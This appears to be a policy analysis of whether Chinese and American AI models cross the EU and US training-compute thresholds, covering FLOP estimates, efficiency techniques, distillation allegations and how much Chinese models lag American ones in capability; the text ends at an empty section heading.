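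Attention compute might put V4-Pro over the threshold even without post-training. It added about 12 percent to the estimate for DeepSeek-V3, and V4-Pro would need only about 3 percent more to cross. V4's attention needs less compute because the model compresses earlier text before comparing new tokens with it. However, DeepSeek lengthened the training passages from about 4,000 tokens to a million during pre-training, and attention takes more compute in longer passages.

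V4-Pro's total is therefore probably about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which would make it a systemic-risk model under the EU's presumption. DeepSeek could still defend a lower number, because under its guidelines the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent, ten times the gap between the basic calculation and the threshold. The total could also differ depending on whether a developer counted from the chips or from the model. For example, DeepSeek recomputed some intermediate results during training to save memory, and a count from the chips would include those operations, which the formula leaves out.

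DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, is clearly below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training, less than DeepSeek-V3, yet its base version beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The larger V4 model, from the same project, is above the threshold or very close to it.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Until December 2026, most outsiders assumed that the strongest American models were well above 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic called this into question by disclosing that most of its 2026 models were below that threshold. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that many of them took considerably less than 10^26 FLOP.

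backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites McCandlish's clarification that the figure includes post-training. This matters because SB 53 counts post-training too.

The legal total for some models could still be higher than Anthropic's figure. A developer that builds a new model by continuing to train an old one must count the compute from both runs. If Anthropic's figures cover each run separately, a model could count as above 10^26 FLOP under the law even if its latest run used less. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user who estimates the size of frontier models, replied to backslashN that OpenAI and Anthropic probably both build new models this way.

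The disclosure casts doubt on Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4, although Anthropic released that model in 2025 and the statement covers only 2026. Epoch AI had little evidence for the estimate and labelled it speculative. It started from its estimate of 1 to 4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reasoned that a larger and newer model must have used much more compute, perhaps as much as GPT-4.5 or Grok-3. Its range for Opus 4 was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so even before the disclosure the model could have been on either side of the American threshold.

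A value in the lower half of that range now looks more likely, because Anthropic had fewer chips in early 2025 than it did later, and McCandlish said that outsiders had generally guessed too high. Anthropic could in principle still have used more compute on Opus 4 than on most of its stronger successors, since better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability.

Nesov's revision shows how large the error could be. He had guessed that the Opus 4 series took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the American threshold. After the disclosure, he calculated that with a quarter of that compute, the models might have about 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion. He now thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, and possibly Opus 5 as well.

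Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so quickly that total training compute has become a poor guide to ability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. Such a developer would still need an enormous amount of compute, much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

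Among OpenAI's models, more compute does not always mean greater ability. GPT-4.5 has the highest compute estimate of any OpenAI model on Epoch AI's list, and it predicts text better than o3 does. But o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while GPT-4.5 scores 137. Kaplan attributes such differences to large-scale reinforcement learning.

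Anthropic's disclosure supports a policy it favors. 机器之心 reports that since June 2026 the company has been calling for a lower threshold for large developers, 10^25 FLOP. It is also the only party with records of its training runs, and admitting that many of its leading models fall outside a safety law is awkward for a company that presents itself as careful.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, gave a very different figure four days earlier. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he put the leading frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. He was arguing that a 10^25 limit would burden smaller developers, and a high figure for the frontier makes that limit look more misplaced. His figure is at least ten times too high for most Claude models, though it may be roughly right for the largest American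 training runs.

### American models above 10^26 FLOP

Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest case of a model above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, based on the training time, the available hardware and statements by Musk and xAI. Epoch AI classes this estimate as high-precision, and Grok-3 would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were more than 4.6 times too high. Grok-3 took about fifteen times as much compute as Grok-2, which Epoch AI put at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

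Anthropic's largest models are probably above the threshold as well. The company said only "most", and Nesov points out that its statement is consistent with a higher total for its top tier, the Claude Mythos and Fable models. He suspects that Opus 5.5 is also above 10^26, and he uses 3 × 10^26 as an illustrative figure for the first Fable model. These are guesses based on prices, hardware and published performance curves, and his earlier guess for Opus was too high.

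Anthropic's next large model will almost certainly exceed the threshold if Nesov's estimate is even roughly right. He expects its pre-training run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic has postponed that run to January 2027. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would delay it by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

Much less is known about OpenAI and Google. OpenAI has published a curve of how well its models predict text, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to an analysis by the evaluator METR, cited by 机器之心, the improvement had become four to ten times faster since the start of 2026. More compute could explain this, but so could better algorithms or data. Anthropic's curve also steepened in 2026, while most of its models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's newest Gemini models could therefore be on either side of that threshold.

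So only a few very large American training runs exceed the American threshold, and many strong American models fall below it. This weakens the critics' second claim, that the leading American models used more compute than the thresholds. The claim is true for the EU threshold. For the California and New York thresholds, it is true of Grok-3 and probably of Anthropic's top tier, but not of most other Claude models of 2026.

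A single Fable or Mythos model above 10^26 FLOP is enough to bring Anthropic under SB 53, including the duty to publish a safety framework. But the law requires transparency reports only for frontier models, so Anthropic could release an Opus model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP without one. DeepSeek doesn't have to publish a report for V4-Pro either, but as far as anyone knows, it also has no larger model that would bring the company under the law.

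### When Chinese models will cross each threshold

The best available study of the trend has data only up to January 2025. Epoch AI compared China's top ten language and multimodal models by training compute at each point in time with the top ten elsewhere. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold a year in the rest of the world. If both rates had continued, the ratio between the two groups would have grown by about two thirds every year.

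The result depends somewhat on the method. When Epoch AI used only the largest model instead of the top ten, the rates were 3.1 for China and 4.2 for the other countries. Another way of fitting the curves gave 3.5 and 4.3. The analysis included 49 Chinese models, and Epoch AI warned that its coverage might be worse for China than for other countries. At the slower Chinese rate, China would have reached in about January 2027 the level that the other countries had reached two years earlier.

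Neither trend seems to have continued. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in early 2023, and growth of 4.8-fold a year from that point would give more than 7 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. That is seven times Sacks's figure and over seventy times the level that most Claude models stayed under. Growth of 2.9-fold a year from Doubao-pro would have produced a Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP by early 2026. ByteDance or another company may have trained one in secret, but the Chinese models with published figures are far below that level.

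The pre-training compute of DeepSeek's largest model has grown more slowly, from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3, reported in December 2024, to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4, reported in June 2026. This is a factor of 2.9 in eighteen months, or about a doubling every year.

At that pace, other leading Chinese developers are about to cross the European threshold or have just done so. With a yearly doubling, GLM-5's successors would reach 10^25 FLOP by autumn 2026, and Kimi's would reach it at about the same time. If DeepSeek keeps doubling its compute each year, its models will reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the second half of 2029, or in the second half of 2028 if growth returns to Epoch AI's rate of 2.9-fold a year.

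These dates assume that the developers can get enough chips. The largest Chinese data centres are still small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. A training run that took a month on all of Colossus 2 would take about fourteen months at Horinger. But a 10^26 FLOP run does not require a site as large as Colossus 2. A developer with 30,000 H100s could finish one in a little over three months. A large Chinese company could probably set aside that many chips, though it would have fewer for research and for serving its customers.

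If Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP per run, Chinese companies can also make much stronger models without crossing the American threshold. Earlier, Kumar and Manning forecast 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to deal with a large number of models or keep raising their thresholds. Based on Anthropic's figures, the American threshold may instead cover too few models.

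## How do Chinese developers get strong models from less compute, and does the legal count see it?

Chinese developers save compute mostly with methods that American developers use too. Many of these methods reduce the number of operations in a training run, which also lowers the legal total. The main exception is distillation, in which a developer trains a model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). The student benefits from the compute used to train the teacher, but the European guidelines exclude that compute from the student's total, and California's statute doesn't mention it.

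### Fewer operations per token

Mixture of experts probably saves more training compute than any other design choice in these models. In each expert layer, a small routing step scores all the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones. DeepSeek-V3 uses about one in 18 of its parameters for each token, and V4-Pro about one in 33.

The real saving is smaller than these ratios suggest, because a sparse model is not as good as a conventional model with the same total parameters. Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model, took about eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that its model outperformed every other open model of the time. But some of the elevenfold difference must come from better data and training methods rather than the sparse design.

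Sparse models are harder to train. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the bonus for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The bonus affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their output gets.

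The mixture-of-experts design originated outside China. Google researchers built GShard, an early large version, and Meta and OpenAI have since released their own. DeepSeek's variant uses more experts and makes each one smaller.

DeepSeek has also made attention more efficient. To compare a new token with earlier ones, a model normally stores two sets of numbers for every earlier token. DeepSeek-V3 stores a single compressed set and reconstructs the rest when needed. This mainly saves memory while the model is answering, so a company can serve more users with the same chips. It matters less for the legal total, because attention made up only about 11 percent of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute.

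### Cheaper operations, same count

DeepSeek used an 8-bit number format called FP8 for most of V3's matrix multiplications. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so a chip can work up to twice as fast, but the number of operations does not change.

Training with 8-bit numbers can cause rounding errors because the format covers a narrow range, so one unusually large value can leave too little precision for the rest. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 at a time for signals passing through the network. It also moved running sums to a more precise format after every 128 terms, because the chip's limited precision had caused errors of nearly 2 percent in a test with 4,096 terms. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with 16-bit training.

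The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and California counts integer and floating-point operations alike. Training in FP8 therefore lowers a developer's bill without lowering its legal total. It can also bring a developer closer to a threshold, because the same budget buys more operations. Renting enough H100s for 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit precision costs $14 million. If FP8 doubled the speed, the same money would pay for up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

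American developers can use FP8 as well. DeepSeek noted that Nvidia's next generation of chips would support scaling in small groups directly.

### General algorithmic progress

Every developer needs less compute over time to reach a given ability, because network design, training methods and data keep improving. The older estimate was that this efficiency doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP a year from now.

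This progress lets a developer with less compute match the leaders after a delay. With a tenth of their compute and full knowledge of current methods, it could match what the leaders achieved 15 months earlier if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 30 months earlier if it improves 2.5-fold a year.

Chinese models have lagged by less than that, about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Seven months of general progress would make up for a compute gap of 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold, so a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would still need a saving of about 3.5-fold to 6-fold from something else.

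The tenfold gap is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10^25, but calls the o1 figure a speculative guess. Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models showed that outsiders can overestimate American models' compute.

Epoch AI doubts that Chinese developers compensate for having less compute by inventing better methods than their rivals. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Many of the most important advances, including the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Scarce compute does encourage efficiency, though, and a developer loses less when a risky design fails in a small training run.

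Copying helps Chinese developers. Several companies released reasoning models within months of o1, some with several times less training compute. But American companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and study its open models. Even a developer that could copy a new method immediately would have to start another training run. Epoch AI assumes such a run takes about three months, and the leaders keep improving during that time.

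### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This can make a model much more capable with little compute. R1 took about 5 percent more chip-hours than DeepSeek-V3, yet its reasoning appeared to rival o1's. Epoch AI considers reasoning a much larger efficiency gain than most other innovations.

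Reinforcement learning often requires a second network that predicts how well an attempt will turn out. DeepSeek's method, GRPO, omits this network and compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts at the same task. This saves compute but does not lower the total counted toward the EU threshold, because the Commission doesn't count the training of such helper networks.

Developers can also replace some training compute with extra computation when the model answers. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that reasons for longer or tries repeatedly.

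No threshold covers the extra computation that reasoning models use to answer, but the omission doesn't clearly favour China. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, and a developer has to supply the extra computation for every answer, which is harder for companies with few chips.

### The distillation allegations

To distil a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. American companies distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from its own R1 series. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model in breach of its terms of use.

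The most detailed accusation came in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

The three companies allegedly used Claude for different purposes. DeepSeek had it grade answers and write out the reasoning behind completed answers. Moonshot sought help with coding, computer use and vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. MiniMax concentrated on coding and the use of software tools, and redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

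Anthropic based the attribution on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest because it competes with the developers it accused and supports chip export controls, which it argues the campaigns undermine. It alleged a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions, but Fortune (2026) reported that it had accused the developers of violating corporate law.

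Other American companies made similar complaints. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions and collect model outputs, Just Security reports. Google documented attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini models. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

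Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Critics accuse the American companies of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without permission.

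### How much distillation explains

Distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold, but less than tenfold, according to Epoch AI, which calls its evidence patchy. Some of that evidence comes from an experiment in which DeepSeek trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the resulting models matched others that had used several times as much pre-training compute. On a mathematics benchmark, the saving was a hundredfold or more. The gap between these results suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the overall saving.

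The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one sixth as many training tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the savings from distillation.

Smaller students are also less capable. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 percent and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8 percent. A student may also do better on the benchmarks its developer had in mind than on other tasks. It probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of tasks.

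Distillation requires little text. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 took about 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, or about 7,700 per exchange. At the same length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have produced 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of the R1 figure. Claude's answers could therefore have been a substantial part of MiniMax's post-training, but they are unlikely to explain much of DeepSeek's progress. DeepSeek may have collected more from OpenAI's models, or from Claude without Anthropic noticing.

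A several-fold saving is about what a developer with a tenth of the compute would need to stay seven months behind. This fits the American account but doesn't prove it. More efficient model designs could also explain the difference, which would be smaller if American models took less compute than outsiders think. Even Just Security, which argues for sanctions in response to distillation, concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign helped.

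### What counts towards the total

The Commission's guidelines list in detail what developers must count, while California's SB 53 has only a short definition. In the table, "not mentioned" means that SB 53 leaves the question open.

| Computation | Commission's guidelines | California's SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
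| Earlier training of a model that the developer builds on | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not mentioned |
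| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Does not count | Not mentioned |

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but they include all computation that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. California's definition covers "computing for the original training run", and a court could decide either way on whether that includes the computation used to generate synthetic data beforehand.

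If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the computation for all 100, because the developer needed them to find the ten. Its guidelines exclude public synthetic data because developers may not be able to tell it apart from other public text. Some in industry object that even private synthetic data is hard to count, since a developer may use only part of a generated dataset and can't easily isolate the computation behind that part.

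The guidelines are more lenient toward companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company has a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training R1 from V3 took at most about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so an outside company that did the same work would stay well below the limit.

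The Commission bases its enforcement of the AI Act on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The counting rules date from July 2025, and the Commission may change its list of exclusions as technology develops. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) refers to guidelines issued in April 2026 and mentions no change to the counting rules.

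### A worked example

Excluding teacher models could decide whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The specialist models that DeepSeek distilled into it count as its teachers. Suppose training them took 5 percent as much compute as pre-training, roughly what R1 added to V3, and the final distillation took another 1 percent.

| Stage | With the specialists' training (10^24 FLOP) | Without it (10^24 FLOP) |
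| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Training the specialists | 0.5 | – |
| Final distillation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10.3 | 9.8 |

The full total is above the threshold, but the total counted under the guidelines is below it. DeepSeek's post-training compute is therefore weaker evidence that V4-Pro crosses the threshold than it first appears. The model may still cross it, because these totals leave out attention compute, which would have to add only about 2 percent to bring the guidelines total up to the threshold.

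Synthetic data could also push the total over the threshold, but only in very large amounts. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, compared with six for training. A model of V4-Pro's size would have to generate about 3 trillion tokens to use 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the amount by which pre-training falls short of the threshold. All of that computation would count, even if the developer kept only a tenth of the text.

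Distilling another company's model adds very little to the total. If MiniMax obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, and the Claude model had 450 billion active parameters (Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 series), generating them took about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the European threshold.

If the law also counted the teacher model's training compute, a distilled model's total could be much higher. Suppose DeepSeek had distilled o1 to make R1. Adding Epoch AI's guess for o1's training compute would raise R1's total from 4 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the European threshold. But DeepSeek could not have calculated this total, because OpenAI keeps o1's training compute secret. Such a rule would also count o1's training again for every model distilled from it.

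American developers benefit from the same gap in the count. They routinely distil their largest models into smaller ones, and SB 53's definition of a smaller model's total compute does not mention the larger model's training. A model distilled from one above SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP can therefore fall below it, just as a Chinese model distilled from Claude can.

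## Are the Chinese models below the thresholds as capable as American ones?

The best Chinese models trail the best public American models by roughly four to eight months, both in general ability and in hacking. They do as well as or better than American models trained with a similar amount of compute. Their safeguards against misuse are mostly weaker, although a recent Chinese model did much better than earlier ones.

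### General ability, in months

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score. This lag is the time between the leading models first reaching a score and a trailing model matching it, and it has ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of the questions together. The commentator scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, unlike a simple average, the index accounts for how hard each benchmark is and can compare models that took different tests.

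The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a simpler version. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task of difficulty 800, which V4-Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

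Two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026 were closer to the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index, which implied a lag of about five months.

| Measurement | Chinese or open-weight model | Comparable American level | Lag |
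| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Leading Chinese models | Best American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Leading open-weight models | Best closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

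These figures are imprecise. The 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range equals almost four months of progress. The drop in the lag from eight months for V4-Pro to six for GLM-5.2 is also weak evidence that Chinese models are catching up, because CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 don't include a test of abstract reasoning, on which V4-Pro did badly.

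The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, frontier progress became about 90 percent faster in April 2024, so a seven-month lag now means a gap of nearly twice as many points as before.

Most published estimates of the lag compare Chinese models with past American ones, but Scaling01 also projected when Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. Extending the overall Chinese trend gave March 2027, 11 months after the launch. The trends for Moonshot and Z.ai alone gave late December 2026, just under nine months after it. Scaling01 thinks even these figures understate the American lead, partly because American companies were holding back stronger models.

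Other estimates fall in the same broad range. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the lag at three to 12 months, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese summary of its report. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. Epoch AI noted that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has also suggested that the gap may be widening.

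Some of these Chinese models may be at or above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. V4-Pro is almost exactly at it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and if it uses the same share of them per token as V4-Pro, it would have crossed the threshold after about 20 trillion training tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on 30.5 trillion, so K3 is probably above 10^25. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would have taken almost 200 trillion tokens.

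### Why some tests show almost no gap

Other comparisons suggest that Chinese and American models are nearly equal. Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record.

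A small percentage difference on Epoch AI's index can mean a lag of months. Scaling01 puts Kimi K3 at 155.5 and Mythos Preview at 161, a gap of about 3 percent, which takes nearly five months to cover at the frontier's average pace. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The choice of tests matters even more. The table gives CAISI's results for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as the percentage of tasks solved or, for PortBench, hidden checks passed. The tests with the largest difference between GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro come first.

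| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
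| FrontierScience (olympiad science) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |

Every model scores above 89 percent on the three mathematics tests, so the tests barely distinguish them. China would appear to have caught up if judged only by the lower half of the table.

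PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are private. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or because the questions appear in their training text, but they have little chance to train on private ones. GPT-5.5 leads V4-Pro by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, compared with seven on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Private questions don't fully explain the larger gaps, since the largest is on the hacking test, which CAISI has published. The tests' difficulty probably matters too.

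Developers also choose which results to publish. In the results DeepSeek published, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but in CAISI's tests it matched a model that was eight months old. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or tool use and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, K3 still scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

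A third-party index can have a similar bias. Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. Scaling01 objects that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of that index, and thinks it measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability. Everyday usefulness may matter more to a company choosing a model to write code.

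The gap between Chinese and American models is often wider on long tasks, but not always. GLM-5.3 ranked second behind Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai attributed all of the model's improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model.

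CAISI's method has its own weaknesses. It weights five areas of ability equally, but CAISI used only one test each for hacking and abstract reasoning, and these gave two of V4-Pro's three worst results. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. A different weighting could easily shorten the lag by some months.

CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which has an interest in the outcome. In the September 2025 news release for its first DeepSeek evaluation, CAISI quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

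But CAISI took several precautions against bias. It chose its tests for V4-Pro before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. Its estimates of how far the Chinese models lag behind American ones are also close to those of Epoch AI, which is not a government body.

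### American models of similar compute

Epoch AI's index covers several models with known or estimated training compute, which allows a comparison at equal compute. Intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Origin | Date | Training FLOP | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) |
| Grok 3 | US | Feb 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 (135.4–140.1) |
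| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | US | Feb 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 (139.0–143.7) |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | China | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 141.8 (139.0–143.8) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 (141.9–148.4) |
| gpt-oss-120b | US | Aug 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 (135.2–143.1) |
| GPT-5 | US | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 (142.8–147.0) |

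Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are the most closely matched pair. They came out 11 days apart and used almost the same compute. The Chinese model scored nearly six points higher, a gap equal to about five months of frontier progress, although the intervals for the two scores overlap slightly.

CAISI (2025) got similar results when it ran Kimi K2 Thinking on eight benchmarks. The model beat gpt-oss on seven of them, including SWE-Bench Verified, where it solved 56 percent of the tasks and gpt-oss solved 43 percent. It lost to gpt-oss only on Cybench, a hacking test, by 40 percent to 49.5. GPT-5 beat Kimi K2 Thinking on seven of the eight, most clearly on Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent.

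One open model from OpenAI may not represent what American companies can do with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's o4-mini, probably also below the European threshold of 10^25, scored 144.9 in April 2025, about the same as Qwen3-235B Thinking, which came out three months later.

Grok 3 is above the American threshold even by this dataset's estimate of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is lower than Epoch AI's earlier one. DeepSeek-R1 came out a month before Grok 3, used about a ninetieth of the compute, and scored about the same. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 was inefficient for its size.

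### Hacking and biology

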